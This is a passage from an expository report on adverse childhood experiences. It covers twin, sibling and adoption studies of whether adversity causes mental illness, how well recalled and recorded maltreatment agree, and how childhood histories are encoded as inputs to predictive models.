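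Other errors would push the estimate up. Comparing twins does not remove the bias that depression introduces into memories of childhood. When the researchers counted only diagnoses made after the twins had answered the questions, the estimates for identical pairs were much weaker and very imprecise. Twins can also differ for reasons unrelated to how anyone treated them, such as a difficult birth.

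The study also found that the number of ACEs is partly heritable. Identical twins' scores were more alike than fraternal twins' scores, and genes accounted for 35% of the variation in the statistical model. The parents' genes cannot explain this difference, because both kinds of twins share their parents. The twins' own genes presumably influence how other people treat them, or what they later remember and report.

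### Other ways to remove confounding

Baldwin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood maltreatment and mental health problems*, pooled 34 quasi-experimental studies with 54,646 participants. Such studies imitate an experiment in circumstances where nobody could run one. Besides twins, they used several other comparisons:

- Sibling comparisons work like those of fraternal twins, but the siblings are of different ages and may have known the family in better or worse times.
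- Fixed-effects studies compare a person with themselves at another time. This removes everything constant about the person, including genes, but leaves in whatever else changed at the same time, such as a father losing his job.
- Propensity score methods compare maltreated people with others who had a similar chance of maltreatment, judging by their recorded characteristics. Anything unrecorded stays in.
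- Natural experiments use adversity that came from outside the family. Under the Ceaușescu regime in Romania, poverty and a ban on contraception led parents to leave thousands of babies in orphanages, and researchers followed some of those whom English families later adopted. The neglect was so extreme that the results may not apply to ordinary homes.

Before adjustment, maltreated people scored 0.56 standard deviations (0.41–0.71) higher on mental health problems than other people. After adjustment, the difference was 0.31 (0.24–0.37). A standard conversion gives odds ratios of about 2.8 and 1.8. The published drop is 45%, but the two estimates come from partly different sets of studies. In the 20 studies that reported both unadjusted and adjusted differences, the adjusted difference was 0.26, a drop of slightly more than half.

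The adjusted results did not differ significantly between methods. This is fairly good evidence of a causal effect, because the methods have different weaknesses. The eight longitudinal studies that controlled for earlier mental health problems found a difference of 0.34 (0.16–0.52), so those problems do not seem to explain the association either. However, the twin and sibling studies share a weakness, since 80 of their 84 estimates relied on people's own accounts of both the maltreatment and their mental health.

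A later Finnish study avoids that weakness by using police and hospital records. Pitkänen, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and sexual victimisation and incident anxiety, mood and substance use disorders*, identified 25,364 young people who were victims of violence and 6,915 who were victims of sexual offences. The researchers excluded anyone previously treated in hospital for the disorders studied. They compared the victims with other children of the same age, sex and region, and with their own unharmed siblings. The table gives hazard ratios.

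| Crime and later disorder | Against other children | Adjusted for family background | Against siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, anxiety | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 (1.8–2.2) |
| Violence, mood | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 (1.7–2.1) |
| Violence, substance use | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 (1.9–2.9) |
| Sexual offence, anxiety | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 (2.3–2.9) |
| Sexual offence, mood | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 (1.8–2.2) |
| Sexual offence, substance use | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 (1.9–2.9) |

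The risk was still about double when victims were compared with their siblings. Some of the siblings may have suffered unreported violence, which would make these ratios too low. The ratios could also be too high, because siblings differ in half of their genes and in the people they spend time with, and 28% of the victims had themselves been recorded as violent offenders. The exposure also overlaps only partly with ACEs. Family or household members committed 26% of the violent offences, and people outside the household who were close to the victim's age committed about half.

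### Household mental illness

Household mental illness is the hardest of the ten standard categories to interpret. When Anna answers yes because of her mother's depression, she gives information about both her home and her own genes. A child's mental health may also affect the parent's. Kyriakopoulos, Beladonas and colleagues (2025) note in *Clinical research updates* that parents of children with a diagnosed mental disorder seem to have a higher risk of depression and anxiety. Ordinary twin and sibling comparisons help little, because a mother's depression affects every child in the house. The Swedish twin study's questions did not cover household mental illness.

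One solution is to study the children of identical twins. Suppose one twin has depression and her sister does not. Each twin's child is genetically as close to the aunt as to the mother, so the cousins have the same inherited risk from that side of the family, on average, but only one grew up with a depressed mother. *Association between parental psychiatric conditions and offspring psychiatric, behavioral, and psychosocial outcomes* (Zhou, Larsson and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 15,603 children of Swedish twins. In an ordinary comparison between families, children of a parent with any psychiatric condition developed anxiety, depression and related conditions at 1.51 times the rate of other children. Between cousins, the ratio was 1.25 (1.14–1.38) for those conditions and 1.28 (1.13–1.44) for any psychiatric condition.

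Of the 27 associations in the study, 20 were no longer statistically significant between cousins. Some of the 20 may still not be zero, because the cousin comparisons had limited data. For suicide, only 151 groups of cousins contained any useful contrast. The design also doesn't control for the other parent's genes. Among twins with a psychiatric condition, 25% had a partner with one, compared with 16% of the other twins. The researchers adjusted for this, but a diagnosis captures only part of a partner's genetic risk. A child's illness could also have made the parent ill. Results for schooling conflict. Zhou and colleagues found worse school performance among children whose parents had anxiety, depression or similar conditions, but *No evidence of parental mental health influencing children's academic achievement* (2026), another within-family study, found no evidence of an effect.

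Comparing ordinary cousins leaves most genetic confounding in place, because first cousins share only about an eighth of their genes. In the Finnish records on household dysfunction, a parent's psychiatric hospitalisation was associated with 1.91 times the rate of psychiatric disorder in the child, and with 1.81 times the rate when cousins were compared. This small drop is therefore only weak evidence that genes matter little.

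Adoption separates genes from upbringing more completely. In *Association between the childhood rearing environment and general and specific psychopathology factors*, Zhou, Larsson and colleagues (2025) compared full siblings from 881 Swedish families. In each family, a biological parent had a record of psychiatric illness, suicidal behaviour or crime, and one child grew up with adoptive parents while a sibling stayed at home. The adopted siblings had lower odds of depression (odds ratio 0.58), drug problems (0.53) and crime (0.57) than those who stayed. These are large differences between full siblings, so the home does affect these outcomes.

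It is less clear which part of the home matters, because adoption changed almost everything about it. For example, 49% of the biological parents had received social welfare, compared with 11% of the adoptive parents. A third of the adoptive couples had a psychiatric diagnosis too. The biological parents may also have given up one child and kept another for reasons that affected the children's later health.

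Researchers can also measure genetic risk directly with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. In a 2022 study of 11,407 British and American children, Baldwin and colleagues found that children with higher scores for mental health problems had slightly more ACEs, with odds ratios of 1.05 in Britain and 1.09 in the United States. Scores for left-handedness and cataracts, included as a check, were not associated with ACEs. Adjusting for the psychiatric scores removed only 3% to 6% of the association between ACEs and children's mental health problems.

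The genetic scores are poor measures of genetic risk, however, and explained less than 2% of the variation in those problems. The researchers therefore estimated that, with scores capturing all the variation that common variants are thought to explain, genetic confounding would account for 60% to 90% of the average association. They warn against relying on the exact percentages, partly because their scores came from studies of adult disorders and may exaggerate the confounding. The estimates for parental mental illness also varied widely. Confounding explained 57% of its association with anxiety and depressive problems in the child in the British sample, but 22% in the American one. For parental crime, confounding explained nearly all of the association.

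*Child maltreatment as a transdiagnostic risk factor for the externalizing dimension* uses genes in another way, called Mendelian randomisation, in which genetic variants associated with maltreatment stand in for maltreatment itself. Children receive their variants at conception, so later illness cannot have altered them. The odds ratio for an effect of maltreatment on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) was 1.90 (1.23–2.91), while the ratio for an effect of ADHD on maltreatment was 1.01. This is some evidence against the idea that the association arises because children's difficult behaviour leads to maltreatment. But the method works only if the variants do not affect ADHD by other routes, and variants that influence a child's temperament could easily do so. The interval for antisocial personality disorder ran from 1.07 to 79, which is too wide to be very useful.

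### How adversity might cause illness

The best-known biological explanation concerns stress hormones. A threat activates the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis, a chain of glands that triggers the release of cortisol. Valiente-Gómez and colleagues suggest that extreme or repeated stress in childhood may make this system oversensitive, so it stays active too long. Short bursts of stress can strengthen immune responses, while chronic stress disturbs or suppresses them, and the resulting inflammation might contribute to heart disease and autoimmune conditions. They cite higher counts of some immune cells in people with PTSD, but this compares adults with and without the disorder, who also differ in smoking, weight and medication. Their review did not test the hormonal or immune steps between adversity and disease.

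The behavioural explanation is simpler. Felitti and colleagues proposed in 1998 that people smoke, drink and take drugs partly to cope with the distress that adversity leaves behind, and that these habits then make them ill. Smoking undoubtedly causes lung and heart disease. There is also reasonable evidence that adversity leads to drug and alcohol problems, because young victims of crime in Finland had 2.3 times their siblings' rate of substance use disorders. This does not show how much of the extra physical illness comes from these habits, and estimates can easily go wrong. Researchers who adjust for smoking as though it were a confounder remove part of the effect they are trying to measure.

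Adversity may also lead to more adversity. Of the Finnish victims of violence, 19% were victims again within the study period. This repeated victimisation is well documented, but it could also result from living in the same dangerous neighbourhood throughout. *Adverse Experiences in Early Childhood and Emotional Behavioral Problems Among Chinese Preschoolers* describes stress sensitisation theory, in which early stress lowers the threshold at which a person reacts to later stress. On this theory, losing a job at 40 would harm Anna more than it would harm someone with a calm childhood.

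All of these pathways are more speculative for physical illness than for mental illness. The quasi-experimental studies of maltreatment that Baldwin and colleagues pooled in 2023 concern mental health, and the meta-analysis lists physical health as a subject for future work. The claim that childhood adversity causes diabetes or heart disease therefore relies much more on ordinary adjusted associations.

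### Predictors and targets

In the invented depression model, where each category multiplies the odds by 1.65, Anna's probability of depression is 27%, or 18% without the point for her parents' divorce. If the model is well calibrated, these figures are correct for people with four categories and people with three. But 18% is not necessarily what Anna's probability would have been if her parents had stayed together. If the causal odds ratio per category were 1.20, the figure within identical twin pairs, her probability would have been about 23%. The 27% prediction would be equally good, but preventing the divorce would have lowered her probability by about three percentage points instead of nine.

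Whether the association is causal affects what to change to help a child. If parental crime predicts a child's problems only because of shared genes, keeping the parent out of prison will do little for the child's mental health, although it may help the family in other ways. The parent's record could still identify a child who would benefit from support. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that teaching children skills to manage emotions and behaviour could reduce their risk even where that risk is inherited.

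A parent's mental illness is a more promising target, and treating it has been tested in randomised trials. In their adoption study, Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials with 2,689 children, in which treating parents with psychiatric disorders halved the children's risk of mental disorder. That is a larger effect than the study of twins' children would suggest, since removing the parent's illness would lower the child's rate by only 22% even if that study's ratio of 1.28 were entirely causal. The trials may have captured short-term benefits, or the programmes may have helped in other ways. According to Zhou and colleagues, programmes that also support parenting or the whole family seem to work better than those that treat only the parent's condition.

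No treatment can lower an adult's ACE score, because the adversity is in the past. If a clinic flags Anna at 45, that can help her only through what the clinic offers next, such as therapy for depression or help to stop smoking. Evidence that her childhood caused her depression would not show that the therapy works, and the therapy might work just as well if her depression were mostly inherited.

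## How adverse experiences are measured, by recall and by observation

Anna's ACE score of 4 is based on what she recalled, at 45, about events decades earlier. A different questionnaire, or records kept by people who visited her family when she was a child, could give her a different score. Researchers who compared adults' memories with such records found that the two mostly identified different people as having had an adverse childhood.

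### The questionnaires

The table compares five widely used instruments. The last three are the Childhood Trauma Questionnaire (CTQ), the World Health Organization's ACE International Questionnaire (ACE-IQ), and PEARLS, a screening form for children's clinics.

| Instrument | Who answers | What it covers | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-item questionnaire | Adults | The ten standard categories | One point per category |
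| BRFSS module | Adults, by telephone | Eight of the ten, without neglect | One point per category |
| CTQ | Teenagers and adults | Three types of abuse and two of neglect, in 25 items | A severity score from 5 to 25 for each type |
| ACE-IQ | Adults, in any country | 13 categories, including bullying, community violence and war | One point per category, for any exposure or only for frequent exposure |
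| PEARLS | Parents, or teenagers themselves | The ten categories, plus hardships such as hunger, unstable housing and discrimination | One point per category; hardships counted separately |

Unlike the other questionnaires, PEARLS asks about a childhood that is still going on. The parent who fills it in may be abusing the child, and may know that the doctor must report abuse. One version of the form therefore lets the family report only how many of the listed experiences the child has had, without saying which ones.

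Small differences in wording change who counts as exposed. The ten-item questionnaire counts respondents only if an adult at home "often or very often" pushed, grabbed or slapped them, or ever hit them hard enough to leave marks, so Anna's two slaps did not count. The BRFSS interviewer asks how often an adult at home hit, beat, kicked or physically hurt the respondent "in any way", not counting spanking, and researchers usually count a single occasion. Under that rule the slaps raise Anna's score from 4 to 5, even though the BRFSS module has two fewer categories. The ACE-IQ includes spanking in the same question as kicking and punching, and under its looser scoring rule a single spanking counts as exposure.

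Cut-offs can differ even within one analysis. *Lifestyle behaviours do not moderate the association between childhood maltreatment* combines three European studies. Two counted physical or emotional abuse only if it was frequent, while the third required only a "yes" answer.

### Comparing recall with records

The Dunedin study in New Zealand has followed 1,037 people born in 1972 and 1973. Every two years from age 3 to 15, staff interviewed the children and their parents, watched mothers with their children, and recorded teachers' concerns. Nurses noted what they saw on home visits. In 2015, four raters trained on the CDC's definitions read these records and marked which of the ten ACEs each child had experienced. At age 38, the participants had answered questions about their childhoods, including those in the Childhood Trauma Questionnaire (CTQ).

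*Lest we forget* (Reuben, Moffitt and colleagues, 2016) compared the two scores for 950 participants. The correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive relationship. Of the participants, 384 recalled more types of adversity at age 38 than their files contained, 209 recalled fewer, and 357 recalled the same number. Kappa, another measure of agreement, was 0.31 (0.27–0.35).

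Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of people on whom the two measures agree, and pₑ is the share on whom they would agree if they were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The Dunedin figure is a weighted kappa, which counts close scores, such as a 2 and a 3, as partial agreement.

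The correction matters because most people were not maltreated, so two useless measures would still agree about most of them. *Psycho‐social factors associated with disagreement between prospective and retrospective measures* (Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) provides figures from E-Risk, a study of British twins. Researchers visited the twins' homes four times when the twins were between 5 and 12, and at 18 the twins completed the CTQ about the years before age 12.

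| | Recalled at 18 | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe maltreatment in records | 42 | 110 | 152 |
| None in records | 138 | 1,765 | 1,903 |
| Total | 180 | 1,875 | 2,055 |

The two measures agree on 1,807 of the 2,055 twins, or 88%. Selecting 152 twins at random for one measure and 180 for the other would be expected to give 85% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.879 − 0.851) / (1 − 0.851), or 0.19. The counts in the table also depend on the cut-off for severity. When Coleman and colleagues included milder maltreatment, the group with recall but no record grew from 138 to 545.

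The E-Risk result is typical. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* (Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues, 2019) pooled 16 studies with 25,471 participants and also found a kappa of 0.19 (0.14–0.24). In the seven studies that used a broad measure of maltreatment, an average of 52% of people with a childhood record of maltreatment did not report it later, and 56% of those who reported it had no childhood record. At those rates, both methods would identify only about 30% of the people whom at least one identifies.

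Agreement between recall and observation is much better for some experiences than for others. In Dunedin, kappa was 0.83 for losing a parent through death, divorce or removal from home. The next highest was 0.16, for substance abuse in the household, and kappa was only 0.07 for physical abuse and 0.02 for emotional abuse. Much of the moderate agreement on total scores therefore comes from parental loss, which is hard to forget or hide and needs little interpretation.

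### Why the two methods find different people

Some of the disagreement comes from gaps in the records. In the 1970s the Dunedin staff did not actively ask about sexual abuse, which professionals then thought extremely rare. The kappa of 0.03 for sexual abuse is therefore poor evidence about participants' memory. Parents are also unlikely to tell a visiting researcher that they beat their child. In E-Risk, the twins who recalled maltreatment that was missing from the records had grown up with less domestic violence than the twins whose maltreatment was both recalled and recorded. Coleman and colleagues suggest that visible violence between parents makes visitors more alert to other signs of harm. Visitors may therefore miss the maltreatment of a child whose parents are not violent to each other.

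Adults' reports of their own childhoods also have gaps. People remember very little from before the age of three, and some have come to see harsh treatment as normal. In *Research Review* (2024), Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues also describe shame, guilt and distrust of the interviewer as reasons for staying silent. Invented abuse seems to be much less of a problem. Coleman and colleagues cite national studies in which about 4% of maltreatment cases that reached the authorities were thought to be deliberate fabrications, a figure that excludes honest mistakes.

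People's answers can also change when they are asked again. The same review describes a study that questioned 7,466 adults twice, 12 years apart, and got inconsistent answers from 39% of them. In an online survey about sexual abuse by people outside the family, 29.5% of respondents changed their answers within four to six weeks (kappa = 0.39). Answers this inconsistent cannot closely match childhood records, however accurate the records are. However, Thurston and colleagues wrote in the protocol for their review that studies generally find repeated reports to be stable.

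People's reports from childhood and adulthood agree poorly even when both are collected with the same kind of questionnaire. Naicker, Norris and colleagues (2017) compared what South African participants had reported while growing up with what they reported as young adults, in *An analysis of retrospective and repeat prospective reports of adverse childhood experiences*. Coleman and colleagues give kappas between 0.05 and 0.34 for this study and a similar American one.

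More detailed interviews might improve agreement between recall and observation. In the 2019 meta-analysis, kappa was 0.22 when adults answered in interviews and 0.11 when they filled in questionnaires. Nivison, Filetti and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited*, used long interviews at ages 19 and 26 in which people from a Minnesota study had described their childhoods. Trained coders rated the events regardless of whether the person called them abuse. Their ratings agreed with the childhood records far better than usual, with a kappa of 0.56.

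This suggests that much of the usual disagreement comes from asking people to classify their own experiences. A man may say his father was strict but loving and then describe repeated beatings. However, the study had only 162 participants, all born to mothers in poverty, and covered only physical and sexual abuse. Abuse was also common in this group, and kappa tends to be higher when the thing measured is neither very rare nor very common. The records were also unusually thorough, with up to 25 assessments per child, so a clinic could not easily repeat this with a ten-item form.

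### Biased memory or subjective experience

Recalled adversity is more strongly associated with mental illness than recorded adversity is. The table shows correlations in the Dunedin study for each measure alone and after adjustment for the other.

| Problem by age 38 | Records | Recall | Records, adjusted for recall | Recall, adjusted for records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor mental health, from interviews | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
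| Poor relationship with partner, self-rated | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Poor physical health, self-rated | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Poor physical health, from medical tests | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Poor working memory, from tests | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Recall is a better predictor than records of every outcome that participants reported themselves. Records better predict the outcomes that researchers tested, but the difference is tiny for the medical tests, so this advantage comes mostly from the working memory test.

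*Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Child Maltreatment and Their Association With Psychopathology* (Baldwin, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found the same for mental illness across 24 studies with 15,485 people. The odds ratio was 2.21 for recalled maltreatment and 1.56 for recorded maltreatment, or 2.14 and 1.27 after adjusting each for the other. This partly explains why the retrospective meta-analysis found an odds ratio of 4.40 for depression and the prospective one 1.61, although the method of measurement makes a much smaller difference within the same people than those two figures suggest.

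One explanation is that present mood distorts memory. People in a low mood recall unhappy events more easily, and someone who is ill may search the past for a cause. Coleman and colleagues' 2024 review cites a study in which depressed people described their parents more negatively than people who had never been depressed, while people who had recovered from depression did not. This pattern would be expected if the depression itself had distorted their memories. In the 12-year study, the people in most distress at the second interview had forgotten the least. Contented people may instead recall too few unhappy events. In Dunedin, agreeable people tended to recall fewer ACEs than their files contained and neurotic people more, but the correlations were only about 0.1.

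The psychiatrist Andrea Danese and the psychologist Cathy Spatz Widom have argued instead that the subjective experience of maltreatment itself leads to mental illness. In 2020 they published a study of 1,196 American adults, some of whom had been the subject of court cases about abuse or neglect as children. According to *Triangulating evidence on the role of perceived versus objective experiences*, people with documented maltreatment who did not report it as adults had minimal extra risk of mental illness. People who did report maltreatment had a raised risk whether or not there was a court record. In King's College London's *Personal accounts of childhood maltreatment matter more for mental health*, Danese suggests that how victims experience and respond to an event may matter more than the event itself.

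People who reported no maltreatment despite having court records of it probably were maltreated, but they may have been younger at the time, or less badly hurt, than those who reported it. Some may also be reluctant to disclose anything, and a person who will not tell an interviewer about abuse may not mention depression either. The adjusted figures have a different weakness, because when a regression includes two imperfect measures of the same thing, most of the association is attributed to the more accurate one. If recall finds many real cases that the records miss, it could show the stronger association for that reason alone.

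Studies that measure illness after the recall are a better test of whether mood at the time of recall explains the link between the two. Danese and Widom (2023), in *Associations Between Objective and Subjective Experiences of Childhood Maltreatment*, followed the course of emotional disorders in adulthood and found that self-reported maltreatment was associated with more recurrences, even after they accounted for current and past mental illness. Baldwin, Caspi and colleagues (2021), in *Population vs Individual Prediction of Poor Health*, found that each ACE recalled at 38 in the Dunedin study was associated with a relative risk of 1.23 for a mental health problem at 45, which fell only to 1.19 after adjustment for sex, social position and self-reported health at 38. The answers at 38 therefore seem to reflect more than a passing mood, although a lifelong negative outlook could affect both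 the recall and the later illness.

The evidence from E-Risk is weaker. The twins with recall but no record were no more depressed, neurotic or lonely than the twins identified by both methods. Coleman and colleagues take this as evidence against biased recall, but only 42 twins were identified by both methods, and low mood could have influenced what they remembered too. The twins with a record but no recall had more social support and less depression than those 42. Support may have led them to see what happened as less serious, or they may have been less harmed by it to begin with.

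Long-term memory probably doesn't fully explain why self-reports differ from records. *Subjective and objective experiences of childhood adversity* (Francis, Tsaligopoulou and colleagues, 2023) compared self-reports with official records and, for bullying, with what classmates said. The participants were under 15 on average, so many were describing recent events. Self-reported and recorded maltreatment still correlated at only 0.32, and the self-reports were again more closely associated with mental illness.

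Both explanations are probably partly right, at least for mental illness. But Dunedin participants with more recorded ACEs had poorer working memory at 38 regardless of what they recalled, so adversity can be harmful even when it is forgotten. A clinic that relies on recall will miss people who have forgotten theirs.

### How misclassification changes an odds ratio

Imagine 1,000 adults, of whom 200 were maltreated as children. Depression affects 60 of the 200 and 80 of the other 800, so the true odds ratio is (60/140) / (80/720), or 3.9. Now suppose that researchers have to rely on one of three imperfect measures:

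- Childhood records miss half of the maltreated people but never include anyone wrongly.
- A questionnaire also misses half, and it wrongly counts 10% of the people who were not maltreated. Depression makes no difference to the answers.
- A second questionnaire works like the first for people without depression. Among people with depression, 80% of the maltreated and 20% of the others report maltreatment.

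| Measure | Counted as maltreated: depressed / not | Everyone else: depressed / not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60 / 140 | 80 / 720 | 3.9 |
| Records | 30 / 70 | 110 / 790 | 3.1 |
| Questionnaire, errors unrelated to mood | 38 / 142 | 102 / 718 | 1.9 |
| Questionnaire, errors related to mood | 64 / 142 | 76 / 718 | 4.3 |

Missing half of the cases lowers the odds ratio only slightly, because 100 maltreated people are a small part of a comparison group of 900. False reports lower it more, because they make up 80 of the 180 people whom the first questionnaire counts as maltreated. Since random errors of this kind weaken an association, a low odds ratio from a poor measure does not show that maltreatment has little effect.

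The odds ratio in the last row is nearly right because two kinds of error roughly cancel in the average. Of the 206 people counted as maltreated, 88 never were, and 82 people who were maltreated are missing from the count, so 170 people are in the wrong group. The share counted as maltreated, 20.6%, is also almost exactly right, so a survey with a believable prevalence can still have misclassified many of its respondents.

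### What a count leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate ACE score would omit much about the severity, duration and timing of adversity. In the Minnesota study, 69 of the people interviewed had a record of physical or sexual abuse. For 54% of them, the abuse took place within a single period of childhood, such as ages 6 to 12, and for 13% it extended over three or four periods. Both groups would get the same point on most questionnaires. The CTQ records severity better, but researchers often reduce its scores to yes or no. Much of the research also omits age at exposure. Thurston and colleagues wanted to test whether the age at which adversity began mattered, but too few studies had recorded it.

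The standard ten categories also leave out bullying and poverty. The ACE-IQ includes bullying, and PEARLS asks about some effects of poverty, such as hunger and unstable housing. But if a clinic uses only the ten-point part of PEARLS, a child who often goes hungry in an otherwise loving home will score 0 or 1, depending on whether the parent counts hunger as neglect.

Parental separation is an awkward category for a different reason. *Adverse childhood experiences and sources of childhood resilience* notes that it is a proxy for stress at home, and that parents who stay together may prolong their conflict. If Anna's parents had stayed together and fought until she left home, her score would have been lower.

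The count also leaves out protective relationships, which can affect both the measurement and the outcome. In E-Risk, twins with maltreatment on record were less likely to report it at 18 if they had described more support from adults at 12. Observation can also change the childhood researchers are trying to record, because a team that finds serious abuse has to act on it. The E-Risk researchers made child-protection referrals, and any children who got help as a result may have had better outcomes than they otherwise would have.

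Some researchers think that the usual lists overlook unpredictability. The Questionnaire of Unpredictability in Childhood includes questions about family routines and whether parents behaved consistently, and a five-item version is short enough for a clinic to use alongside PEARLS. It could identify a child who has not been hit or neglected but never knows who will be at home after school.

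## How childhood histories become inputs to a model

Before a model can use Anna's childhood, someone has to turn it into numbers. This step is called encoding, and it loses much of the detail. Houtepen, Heron and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse childhood experiences in the children of the Avon Longitudinal Study*, started with 59,608 variables on a British birth cohort. They screened 6,140 questions about adversity and kept 541 that could each be reduced to yes or no, as the basis for ten standard ACEs.

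### Six ways to encode a childhood

The table shows how six encodings would represent Anna, whose ACE score is 4, and Ben, whose uncle sexually abused him for six years.

| Encoding | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 4 | 1 |
| Four or more | Yes | No |
| Ten yes/no features | Emotional abuse, household drinking, mental illness, divorce | Sexual abuse |
| Frequency levels | The same four, with emotional abuse at the top level, plus physical abuse for the two slaps | Sexual abuse at the top level |
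| Latent classes (invented) | 82% likely to be in the high-adversity group | 24% likely to be in the high-adversity group |
| Threat and deprivation | Threat 1, deprivation 0 | Threat 1, deprivation 0 |

A logistic model that uses a count of adverse experiences has a single weight, b, instead of one for each of the ten experiences, so a parent's imprisonment and years of sexual abuse raise the log-odds by the same amount. Ten yes/no answers can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, but the count has only 11 possible values, and a score of 4 covers 210 different combinations. A single weight is easy to estimate, though, even from a small study.

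A cutoff at four assumes that risk jumps between 3 and 4 ACEs and is level on either side. Anna gets the same value as someone with all ten ACEs, and if she forgot the divorce she would get the same value as someone with none. *Validation of a Bayesian Learning Model to Predict the Risk for Cannabis Use Disorder* (Ruberu, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by using cutoffs. Its model uses seven features, including a measure of ACEs, to predict which young cannabis users will develop a disorder. A simpler version split the six continuous features at their medians and counted each person's risk factors. The AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.71 in a New Zealand cohort and from 0.66 to 0.61 in a Michigan one. The simpler version dropped the model's weights as well as the detail in the continuous features, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the drop cannot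 be attributed to the cutoffs alone.

With ten yes/no features, a model can fit a separate weight for each category from the data. A logistic model still adds the ten effects together, so a father's drinking raises the predicted log-odds by the same amount whether or not he is also violent. The builder can add a feature for a combination, but there are 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples. Flexible models such as decision trees search for combinations automatically, but they need data from many more people to find them reliably. Adversities also tend to occur together, so it can be hard to tell from the data which of two categories should get the weight.

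Recording how often something happened keeps some of the detail that a yes/no feature discards. BRFSS respondents, for example, report whether a parent hurt them never, once or more than once, which a builder can encode as 0, 1 or 2. Anna, who was slapped twice, still gets the same value as someone who was beaten for years. If the level enters a logistic model as an ordinary number, going from never to once changes the predicted log-odds by exactly as much as going from once to more than once.

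Latent class analysis assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical adversities. An algorithm estimates the size of each group and how common each adversity is within it. Suppose that it finds two groups from three questions:

| | Low-adversity group | High-adversity group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 80% | 20% |
| Sexual abuse | 5% | 40% |
| Emotional abuse | 10% | 70% |
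| Household drinking | 15% | 60% |

Ben answers yes, no and no. People in the low-adversity group who answer this way make up 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 3.06%, of the population. Those in the high-adversity group make up 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.96%. The probability that Ben belongs to the high-adversity group is therefore 0.96 / (0.96 + 3.06), or 24%. If the builder assigns everyone to their most likely group, Ben is classed as "low adversity" despite six years of sexual abuse. Multiplying the percentages assumes that the adversities are unrelated within each group. The researchers choose the number of groups, and the groups they find in one sample may not reappear in another.

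The psychologists Katie McLaughlin and Margaret Sheridan proposed two dimensions instead. *Threat* covers harm or the danger of harm, such as beatings or violence between parents. *Deprivation* is the absence of things a child normally gets, such as attention and conversation. Scoring each dimension separately assumes that experiences within a dimension affect children in similar ways, and that the two dimensions affect them differently. It also requires every experience to fit into a dimension. The insults Anna grew up with are a threat, but her mother's depression, her father's drinking and the divorce don't clearly belong to either dimension. Leaving them out removes three of her four points and gives her the same scores as Ben.

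### High-risk patterns instead of a count

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the ACE Score*, looked for combinations of ACEs associated with a higher risk of depression, using the answers of 49,547 adults in ten states to the 2023 BRFSS. Four ACEs were yes/no features. Physical abuse, verbal abuse, sexual abuse and violence between parents each had three frequency levels. The last two features were how often an adult made the respondent feel safe and how often an adult met their basic needs, each on a five-point scale from "all of the time" (0) to "never" (4). Together, these features allow 2⁴ × 3⁴ × 5², or 32,400, possible profiles. Most of them match nobody in the survey or only a handful of people.

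To get around this, Zhang and colleagues assumed that more exposure never lowers the risk. Let η(x) be the probability of depression among people with profile x. If profile x′ is at least as severe as x on every item, then

η(x) ≤ η(x′)

This assumption, called monotonicity, lets the researchers use data on common profiles to assess rare ones. They tested each profile against a 17.2% risk of depression, which is about twice the odds for people with no ACEs. The test for a profile uses everyone who has that profile or a milder one. If depression is too common among them to be consistent with a risk below 17.2%, the profile counts as high-risk. So does every more severe profile, even one that nobody in the survey has. The procedure has at most a 5% chance of labeling one or more profiles high-risk when their risk is below the threshold.

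Monotonicity, the assumption that an additional adversity never lowers risk, is reasonable for most pairs of profiles, but there are likely exceptions. If a divorce ends years of violence, or a violent father goes to prison, the child may be better off even though the event adds a point to the score. The method cannot detect such cases because the assumption rules them out.

The researchers split the data into states that voted Democratic and states that voted Republican in the 2024 presidential election. They explored the Democratic half, picked 4,616 candidate profiles from it and tested these in the Republican half. The resulting high-risk group contains 8.8% of all respondents. Seventeen minimal patterns define it, each of which drops below the bar if one removes any item or lowers its level. Four of them are:

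- household mental illness, repeated verbal abuse, and sexual abuse at least once
- household mental illness, household substance abuse, repeated verbal abuse, and feeling safe less than all of the time
- household mental illness, household substance abuse, a household member in prison, parental divorce, and repeated sexual abuse
- household substance abuse, parental divorce, violence between the parents, physical abuse, repeated verbal abuse, repeated sexual abuse, and feeling safe less than all of the time

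Thirteen of the 17 patterns include household mental illness, and every one includes repeated verbal abuse or repeated sexual abuse. When the researchers coded the ACEs in the Democratic half as yes or no, they found only two minimal patterns, each with five ACEs. When they coded them by frequency, they found 22, some with only three ACEs.

For example, two people, Clara and David, could each have an ACE score of 3. Clara's mother was depressed, her father swore at her for years, and a neighbour sexually abused her once. She fits the first pattern. David's father drank and went to prison, and his parents divorced, but his mother always made him feel safe and met his needs. He fits none of the 17 patterns. A cutoff at three would flag both people, but raising it to four would miss them both.

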